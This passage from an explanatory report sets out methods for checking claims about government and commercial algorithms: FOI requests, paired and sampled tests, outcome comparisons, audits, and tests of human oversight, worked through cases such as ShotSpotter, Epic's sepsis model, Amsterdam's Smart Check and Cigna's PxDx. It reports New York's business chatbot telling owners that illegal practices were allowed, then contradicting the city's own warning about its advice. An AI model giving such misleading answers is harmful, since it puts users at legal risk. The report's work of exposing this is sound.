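Of the 51 requests, about 14% got a full answer and another 47% a partial one. They produced 44 different documents, but only one, the fairness analysis of February 2024, was an audit for bias. Asking for specific documents did not guarantee getting them. In autumn 2020 DWP refused requests for named documents about its new fraud intelligence service, including training manuals and impact assessments.

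These percentages should not be applied to other agencies or subjects, because the study covers one department, one website and one sensitive topic, and leaves out requests sent by email. Brauneis and Goodman's older requests to American agencies met a different obstacle, since the agencies often didn't have the facts. An appeal can help when an agency is withholding a document, but not when the agency never asked its supplier for one.

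### Sending requests in bulk

A checker can compare many organisations by sending them all the same request. WhatDoTheyKnow, which is run by the charity mySociety, has a paid service for this. In 2025 mySociety helped several small groups use it and found that the hard part was choosing exact questions and handling the replies, according to its *What we've learned about building datasets with FOI*. One group wrote to 133 universities in July and was still receiving answers in December. The charity now recommends a trial with ten organisations first. Another group found while preparing its requests that the data it wanted was already public, so it did not need to send a batch.

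Newer tools also use language models to read the replies. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, PublicAlgo, which covers European governments, combines a register, a system for sending requests and automated analysis of the documents. This could save a lot of reading, but a model that confuses "we hold no error rate" with "we refuse to release the error rate" would misreport a gap in testing as secrecy, or the reverse. Anyone publishing such results should check a sample by hand and link each statement to the original reply.

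Agencies have also begun to automate their side of the process. Volunteers read more than a hundred reports by US agencies for MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA* (2024). The State Department had trained a model on past human decisions to help declassify diplomatic cables, while other agencies mostly used software to search, sort and redact files. Adam Marshall, a lawyer for press freedom, warned that a model trained on past redactions could learn to withhold too much.

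Freedom-of-information requests do burden agencies, though good figures are scarce. In the Lotz case, DWP reported spending 26.5 hours on the tribunal's questions, before any work on extracting the code. Lotz disputed that all this work was necessary, and most requests are simpler. But if 133 universities each spend three hours answering a question, that adds up to about 400 hours of work, while sending the question takes a few minutes. Agencies could avoid much of this work by publishing a document once somebody has obtained it. According to the tribunal in Hurfurt's case, DWP doesn't keep a register of what it has released.

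### What requests cannot reach

Freedom-of-information laws rarely cover private companies. A requester can get a company's documents if a public body has copies, or if the company holds them on the body's behalf. Documents about a bank's credit model or a private employer's recruitment software are normally unavailable. Even for public systems, a requester may get little more than the supplier's name. The UK Department for Work and Pensions named several companies that had helped to develop its fraud software, but refused to release accuracy figures or trial evaluations.

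The documents may also be wrong or out of date. The law gives access to information as the public body holds it, correct or not, and the ICO told Lotz that it had no power to decide whether DWP's explanation was true. Delays make the problem worse, as in Hurfurt's case, which ended almost four years after he asked for "current" assessments. DWP's fairness figures for 2024–25 describe the model before the planned retraining, so they can't show how the retrained version treats people.

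## Testing and inspecting the system itself

Documents can be out of date, so a checker who wants to know how a system behaves now has to run cases through it or compare its results with what actually happened.

### Three outside tests

The simplest test an outsider can run is to ask the system questions with known answers. It suits chatbots, search tools and anything else the public can use. One wrong answer refutes a claim that the system is always right, but estimating how often it is wrong takes many questions. Systems that run on language models may answer the same question differently each time, so the checker should ask it more than once.

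Paired cases test whether a particular trait affects the result. Suppose a checker sends a landlord's screening program 200 rental applications, each in two versions that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. In 180 pairs, both versions get the same result. In the other 20, the program accepts only one version, and in 16 of those it accepts the one with the man's name. If the name made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one accepted, and the man's would be accepted in 16 or more of the 20 pairs only about 0.6% of the time. The checker can therefore reject the claim that the name has no effect. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair with different results is enough to show that the name has an effect.

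Even if changing only a person's gender or another trait doesn't change a system's output, the system may still treat groups differently, because its other inputs may correlate with that trait. The welfare model that Amsterdam piloted in 2023 wrongly flagged women more often than men, although changing only an applicant's gender could not have changed the score because the model did not use gender as an input.

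Comparing predictions with later outcomes can refute a claim about accuracy on real cases. It is usually hard to establish the outcome independently of the prediction. If a benefits office investigates only the people its model flags, it learns how many flags were wrong but not how much fraud the model missed. A prediction can also change the outcome, as when a doctor responds to an alarm and prevents the predicted illness.

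### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its program makes errors in at most 1% of cases. A checker takes a random sample of 300 cases from the office's files and finds 9 errors. At a true rate of 1%, the expected number is 3. The chance of exactly *k* errors is

C(300, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(300 − *k*)

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 300. Adding up the chances for 0 to 8 errors gives about 99.6%, which leaves about 0.4% for 9 or more. A true rate below 1% would make 9 errors even less likely, so the claim is almost certainly false. The sample is less precise about the real rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%.

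Five errors in a sample of 300 would not have been enough to show that the program's error rate was above 1%. A program with a 1% error rate averages three errors in a sample of that size, but it produces five or more about 18% of the time.

A system that makes errors can still show none in a test sample. If its true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An error-free sample of 300 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, so a vendor who claims an error rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without an error to support it.

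All of this assumes a random sample. Suppose 90% of the office's cases are routine, with one error in 300, and 10% are difficult, with an error rate of 7%. The overall rate is 1%, as the vendor claims. If the checker draws 300 cases from complaints and half are difficult, the sample should contain about 11 errors, so finding 9 is no evidence against the vendor's claim. If the vendor instead picks 300 routine cases, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors. That chance would be the same even if the program got half of the difficult cases wrong, which would raise the overall rate to 5.3%. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias if it is selected in the same way.

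A biased sample can still support some conclusions. Any confirmed error disproves a claim that the program never makes errors. If the program has handled only 600 cases in total, nine confirmed errors mean an error rate of at least 1.5%, however the checker found them.

### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Reporters at The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, asked the chatbot about housing, labour and consumer law and compared its answers with the rules. They published the results in March 2024 as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*.

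The chatbot answered that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, that a restaurant could refuse cash and that employers could take workers' tips. All three are illegal in New York, with narrow exceptions. Asking in other languages, a simple paired test, produced similar errors. Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal aid organisation, then tried the chatbot, which answered that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on residential rents.

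The reporters also checked whether the chatbot's answers were consistent. It once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the chatbot usually got the voucher question wrong, but it doesn't show how often it was wrong on other questions.

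The city replied that the chatbot was a pilot that would improve and had already given "thousands of people" accurate answers. The reporters' test doesn't contradict this, because they chose their own questions. A chatbot that gets 90% of its answers right can help thousands of people and still give hundreds of others advice that would break the law if followed. The city could have supported its reply by having a lawyer check the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions from real users. It would have had to draw the sample promptly, since it generally deleted user data within 30 days.

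The test showed that the chatbot did not provide the promised trusted information on some basic legal questions. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems and said his staff would fix them. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes. They also repeated a lawyer's question about withholding rent, word for word, and got two answers that differed greatly from the one he had received. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time.

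The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. The errors from 2024 are weak evidence about chatbots that run on today's models, but the same test would work on those chatbots.

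### Gunshot alerts in New York

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that pick up possible gunfire. Software classifies each sound, and a company employee reviews it, usually within a minute. If the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot, the police get an alert. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) paid the company $45.4 million between August 2014 and June 2023. In June 2024 the city's comptroller, who audits its agencies, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which compared the alerts with what officers found when they arrived.

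The contract requires a score of at least 90%, which the NYPD calculates as follows:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

In Manhattan in February 2022 the score was 105 / (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. The auditors objected that the formula ignores false alarms, but each false alarm actually raises the score because it counts as an alert sent. If the company had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for fireworks, its score would have risen to 270 / 300, or 90%.

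In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%) from evidence such as shell casings, video, witnesses or emergency calls. They found that 47 alerts (5%) had another cause, such as firecrackers. For the remaining 771 (82%), they found no evidence either way. The confirmed share was between 8% and 13% in each of the first six months of 2023, and 20% and 17% in the two months of 2022 that the auditors examined. The auditors chose one of those two months, July 2022, for its low contract score, and warned that their results were "not projectable" to other periods. That warning matters less for 2023 because they examined six consecutive months.

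The company, SoundThinking, objected to the auditors' reading of the unconfirmed alerts. In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (2024), its chief executive, Ralph Clark, and two board members, William Bratton and Marc Morial, pointed out that people who fire guns leave the scene and sometimes pick up the casings. The NYPD made a similar argument. They are right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. Between 13% and 95% of the June alerts could have been real gunfire, depending on what caused the 771 unconfirmed ones.

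Both sides have made claims that go beyond this evidence. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the comptroller, Brad Lander, said the system sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time", which counts every unconfirmed alert as false. SoundThinking (2025) reported an average "accuracy rate" of 94% for 2024. It cited this rate next to the contract's 90% target, so the rate presumably comes from the same formula and ignores false alarms. To narrow the range, the police could have independent experts listen to recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, or set off firecrackers and fire test shots at times the company doesn't know.

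The auditors also tested a claim about response times. Public data suggested that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than emergency calls, but those calls included burglaries and robberies. When the auditors compared the alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors, the difference shrank to 1 minute 38 seconds. The NYPD replied that people often wait before they call. This is plausible, and counting that delay would increase the difference, but nobody knows by how much.

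Another of the company's claims is hard to test because the sample is biased. SoundThinking cites research that over 80% of gunfire goes unreported to the emergency number. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 (27%) had no emergency call. These figures are compatible because an emergency call is one way to confirm a shooting, so shootings with calls are overrepresented among the confirmed cases.

The NYPD rejected the recommendation to evaluate the system more thoroughly before renewing the contract. In February 2025 Lander declined to register the renewal on procedural grounds, not because of the audit. Thirteen days later SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

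Other cities are still buying gunshot detection technology on limited evidence. In December 2026 the Phoenix, Arizona, city council approved up to $6.1 million for FireFLY, another company's system (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). An internal police evaluation found that response times in the covered areas had fallen from 18 to 12 minutes. But Phoenix also opened two real-time crime centres in the years it added most of its sensors, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from FireFLY. Buchanan also cites two research reviews from 2026. One found no consistent reduction in crime from gunshot detection, and the other found no evidence of better public safety, though most of the studies they covered examined other systems.

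### Predicting sepsis

Hospitals can learn much more from outcomes, because they eventually find out which patients became ill. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such models by AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

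Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of that version and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, from the University of Michigan in 2021, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases at the threshold examined, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

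One of the Michigan researchers nevertheless said Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. A vendor can therefore calculate a figure correctly without answering the buyer's question. Before comparing two accuracy figures, a checker has to find out what was counted as a correct prediction in each.

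Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the company's claim.

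The new version still produces many false alarms. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Out of 1,000 patients in Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 of the other 959, so only 13% of the flags were correct. At the best site, 26% were correct. A buyer who sees only the AUROC of 0.82 would not expect this, because AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is.

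Several other choices affect the result:

- The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. A hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many more patients or get many more alarms.
- The model produces a score every 15 minutes. The main figures count each visit once. If every score counts separately, and a high one is correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, Michigan's AUROC falls to 0.75 and staff would have to evaluate 69 high scores to find one correct warning.
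- On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% and not 60%.

In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version of its sepsis model, but more than 100 still used the first. A patient who reads that a hospital "uses Epic's sepsis model" needs to know which version it uses.

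### Rotterdam's fraud scores

People on welfare can't run test cases through the model that scores them, and they may never learn that it exists. Rotterdam started using such a model in 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). The consultancy Accenture had built it to estimate which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were most likely to be committing fraud, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The city paused it in 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results.

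Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a system like this. It sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam released the material, though Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials sent some of the key information by accident.

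With the model and its data, the reporters could reconstruct the system, see which personal facts it used and calculate scores themselves. In a story written with WIRED, they reported that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. This is good evidence about the scores, but it doesn't show how many people the city investigated because of them, since officials made that decision. Rotterdam also told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, which an outsider could not have learned from the scores.

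### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications that deserved investigation, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. Lighthouse Reports requested the documents and code in January 2023, while the city was still developing the model, and the city complied immediately. Smart Check was a type of model whose workings people can read. It used 15 facts about an applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

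The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model. "Sound" applications are those that did not need investigation.

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
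|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on three of the four measures. On the fourth, flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so an official who wanted to defend the model could have published only that result.

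No threshold would make all four rows equal for both groups. The figures imply that about 60% of applications from people without Dutch nationality deserved investigation, against 47% of those from Dutch applicants. If the first two rows were equal for both groups, the third, which is their product, would be equal too. The fourth is the third divided by the share of sound applications, which differs between the groups, so it would differ unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly. A more accurate model can still improve on several measures at once, contrary to Lighthouse Reports' argument that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

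The city chose to equalise the third measure, so that the burden of wrongful investigations would fall evenly on each group. To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. In the original model, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. After the change, the two groups were nearly equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

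From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city carried out more investigations, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In late November the city shelved the project. *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the system as out of use since September 2023 but leaves the start date blank.

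The training data probably explain part of the failure. More than half of the past cases in the data were labeled "investigation-worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, which the city could have corrected by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The model had also completely replaced selection by staff during the pilot, so there was no longer anything to compare it with.

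Data protection law prevented the city from giving reporters the applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, the city ran them, and the reporters received totals for eight demographic splits, such as gender and nationality, at each stage of the project. This method would have allowed the city to invent the numbers, but the reporters saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new results differed slightly from its own bias report. Checkers who use this method should ask the organisation to save the exact data and code behind every published figure, so that it can repeat the calculation later.

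### Nine algorithms before the Dutch auditors

A national audit office can demand access that journalists have to negotiate for. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the government was using. It checked them against a list of basic requirements that it had drawn up the year before in consultation with many public bodies, because the government had no such list. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

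| Organisation | What the algorithm was for | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Deciding whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assessing firms' applications for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
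| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awarding housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether foreign nationals have already registered | No agreement with its contractor about who was responsible for what |
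| National Office for Identity Data | Assessing the quality of passport photographs | The same, and no means of verifying the results independently |

Six of the nine organisations, presumably the six that failed, did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An outside test would not reveal this, because the housing benefit algorithm could get all 300 test cases right even if someone without authorisation could change its data.

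The passport case shows how a fault in a contract can hide a fault in a system. An algorithm that assesses photographs might reject those of some ethnic groups more often. The auditors found that the office could not have known whether this was happening, because it depended on its contractor for the answer. They did not report that it had happened.

Six of the nine algorithms failed, but that rate can't be applied to all Dutch government algorithms, because the auditors chose ones with a large impact or a high risk, across different policy areas and types. The sample is also from 2022, and the state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action. However, the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. They also warned against switching algorithms off too readily. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal care budgets,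 its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### What each kind of access adds

| Material | What it revealed | Why an outside test would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model | Smart Check's 15 inputs and its threshold | An applicant sees only whether an investigation follows |
| Data | The excess of suspicious cases in Smart Check's training data | A test can find too many flags, but not where they come from |
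| Logs | The 427 hours that New York officers spent in June 2023 on alerts that led to no confirmed shooting | Testing the microphones doesn't measure the work that follows an alert |
| Interviews and internal documents | Rotterdam's lack of bias tests; the Dutch organisations' ignorance of who had access | A system can give correct answers despite both |

Logs are often inconvenient to use. The NYPD recorded when officers arrived at an alert in one dataset and when they closed the case in another, so the comptroller's auditors had to match the two by hand. Their total time also counts each alert once, however many officers attended, and would double if two had gone to every call. Interviews are quicker, but people may not know the answer or may not want to give it.

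Reading the code is probably the most overrated kind of access. Amsterdam's developers had all the code, a model they could read line by line and thorough bias tests, but they still launched a pilot with a bias they had not predicted. They discovered it by counting how many people the model had wrongly flagged. An inspector with time for only one request should usually ask for recent outcomes, broken down by group, and turn to the code if the outcomes look wrong.

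## Testing whether human oversight is real

An organisation can admit that its system makes mistakes but say that a human makes the final decision. To test that statement, a checker has to split it into five claims: the reviewer sees the evidence, has time to consider it, has the authority to disagree, sometimes does disagree, and catches the system's errors. The public expects the last of these, and the other four matter because they make it possible. Registers do little to help test these claims, as the Canadian records showed.

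### Evidence, time and authority

A reviewer who sees only a fraud score can't notice that it is based on last year's income. To find out what reviewers see, the checker can sit beside one and note which documents appear on the screen and which take extra clicks. A log of the files reviewers opened covers more cases.

A checker can test whether reviewers have enough time by dividing their total hours by the number of cases. Suppose an office has four reviewers with 120 hours a month each, and its system handles 10,000 cases a month. The reviewers have 480 hours, or 28,800 minutes, which is under three minutes a case. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, they can read at most 2,880 files, leaving 7,120 unread. But the average can also make an office look worse than it is. The same four people could spend 20 minutes on each of the 500 hardest cases and still have about two minutes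 for each of the rest. The checker should therefore ask how review times vary between easy and hard cases.

Review times can refute a claim of careful review if they are very short, but even long ones can't confirm it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. The workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they took equally long whether their answers were right or wrong.

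Staff's authority to override a system depends on the rules and the software. Of California's two risk scores for prisoners, staff can override only COMPAS. Software can discourage staff from disagreeing even when they are allowed to. In Beck's experiment, half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures. They were no less accurate, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, the result suggests that staff will override fewer recommendations if they have to justify each override but can accept a recommendation with one click.

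### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For each test or treatment, the program checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna will pay. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors to be denied. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

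The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal Cigna documents and found that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 6,050 hours, about 25 times the 240 hours available over two months to a reviewer who works 120 hours a month.

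Former employees described the same practice. One doctor told the reporters it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received the care before the review. It did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. The stated purpose doesn't answer the charge, because a system that speeds up payments can also speed up denials. Logs showing that doctors had opened the patients' files would have answered it.

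The denial letters made claims about medical necessity, which weakens even the better defence that a doctor needs only seconds to confirm that a diagnosis isn't on a list. One patient's letter stated that his $350 vitamin D test was "not medically necessary", and he appealed twice before an independent doctor found that it was necessary. His case doesn't show how often PxDx denials were wrong.

The number of successful appeals wouldn't show whether human oversight is real either. In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 out of 300,000. If every denial had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded, Cigna could still have reported that it reversed only 5% of its decisions. A checker needs the share of appeals that succeed and an independent review of a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

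A court can order a private insurer to hand over documents that a freedom-of-information request wouldn't reach. Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge later ruled partly for Cigna but left the patients a narrow opening to continue, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and several of its witnesses had testified, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed timetable, the parties will still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

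### What a high agreement rate shows

An organisation may have no data on how long reviews take but know how often its reviewers change a result. The percentage of results they change is the override rate, and the rest is the agreement rate.

Suppose the system and the reviewer are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree in 82%. If the office's records show 99% agreement, the reviewers are probably deferring to the system. Two independent judges would each have to be right about 99.5% of the time to agree that often.

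High agreement between a reviewer and a system is weaker evidence of deference if most cases are easy. Suppose both are always right on 96% of cases, and each is independently right three times out of four on the remaining 4%. They agree on 62.5% of the hard cases and 98.5% of all cases, without any deference. Shared errors also raise agreement. A reviewer and a system that are each right 90% of the time agree in every case if they get the same 10% wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated file.

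One way around this problem is for the office to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see the system's recommendation. If they agree with the system 82% of the time without seeing its recommendation and 99% of the time when they see it, the recommendation accounts for the difference. The higher agreement may be an improvement if the system is better than the reviewers, so the checker also needs to know which decisions were correct.

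Another way to test human oversight is to compare how often reviewers override the system with how often it is wrong. If the system gets 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong and reviewers change only 100 results, they corrected at most 100 of the errors and missed at least 90%, even if most cases were easy.

Reviewers who often override a system may improve its decisions or make them worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a sentencing study in which a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. In another study, which covered 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. Reviewers may also intervene at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway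 Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

VioGén, a program used by Spanish police, estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the program produces a risk level. The level affects what protection the police give her, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in greater danger.

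Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk of gender violence, and they accept the risk level it assigns about 95% of the time, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may date from 2014, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a study from that year. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm, although Spain's interior ministry designed VioGén to make recommendations.

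That conclusion is plausible, but the 95% doesn't prove it. Many cases may be clear, and officers also enter the answers, so their view of a case may have influenced the score before they accepted it. The checker would need to compare what happened to women whose level an officer had raised with what happened to similar women whose level stayed the same.

Published outcomes show that accepting a low score can be dangerous. According to interior ministry figures cited by The New York Times, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women who had been assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

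The 55 deaths don't show how well the program ranks women by risk unless we also know what share of all women received those ratings. If 80% did, even random ratings would put about 78 of the 98 victims in that group. Still, these 55 files are the best place to start testing oversight. An inspector could read what each officer knew at the time and judge whether there was a reason to raise the risk level.

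Nobody outside the government has been able to do this systematically. From 2018 onwards, Eticas repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but didn't act on it, so Eticas tried to reconstruct the system from outside. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95% figure describes the system before the overhaul, and the police would have to measure the override rate again.

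### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error test, someone places known wrong recommendations among real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. This directly measures how well reviewers detect errors, while override rates provide only indirect evidence.

1. *Choose cases with a settled answer.* Closed files work well if an appeal or a later investigation has established the right result.
2. *Plant the kinds of error that the system really makes.* In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table. When they had to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. An office that planted only typing errors would get a flattering result.
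3. *Keep the errors rare and the timing secret.* Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If a third of the recommendations are suddenly wrong, they will notice.
4. *Stop the planted cases before they take effect.* Nobody should lose a benefit because of a test.
5. *Count wrong corrections too.* A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The office can reject a claim that its reviewers catch well over half of errors, but it can't tell whether they catch a third or a half. If they caught 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. These intervals assume that each error is an independent trial, so the real uncertainty is larger if one careless reviewer handled half of them.

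Counting the correct results that reviewers wrongly change can alter the verdict on human oversight. Suppose the system gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of these errors leave 300. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct results, they add 190 errors, for a total of 490, so 10,000 reviews have reduced the number of errors by only ten.

A seeded-error test is less suited to finding discrimination, because a biased recommendation may look reasonable in each case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three candidates to interview from sets of five résumés. The candidates were about equally qualified, so no single choice was an obvious mistake. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up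 to 90% of the time. A checker can detect this kind of failure by giving paired cases to different reviewers, or by comparing the final decisions by group.

### How well reviewers do in experiments

Professionals don't necessarily notice when an AI discriminates. The European Commission (2025) summarized an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were equally likely to follow an AI that discriminated and one programmed to be fair. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions and achieved more than adding a reviewer, although the participants' own biases still affected the results.

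Medical experiments have tested whether experts catch individual errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

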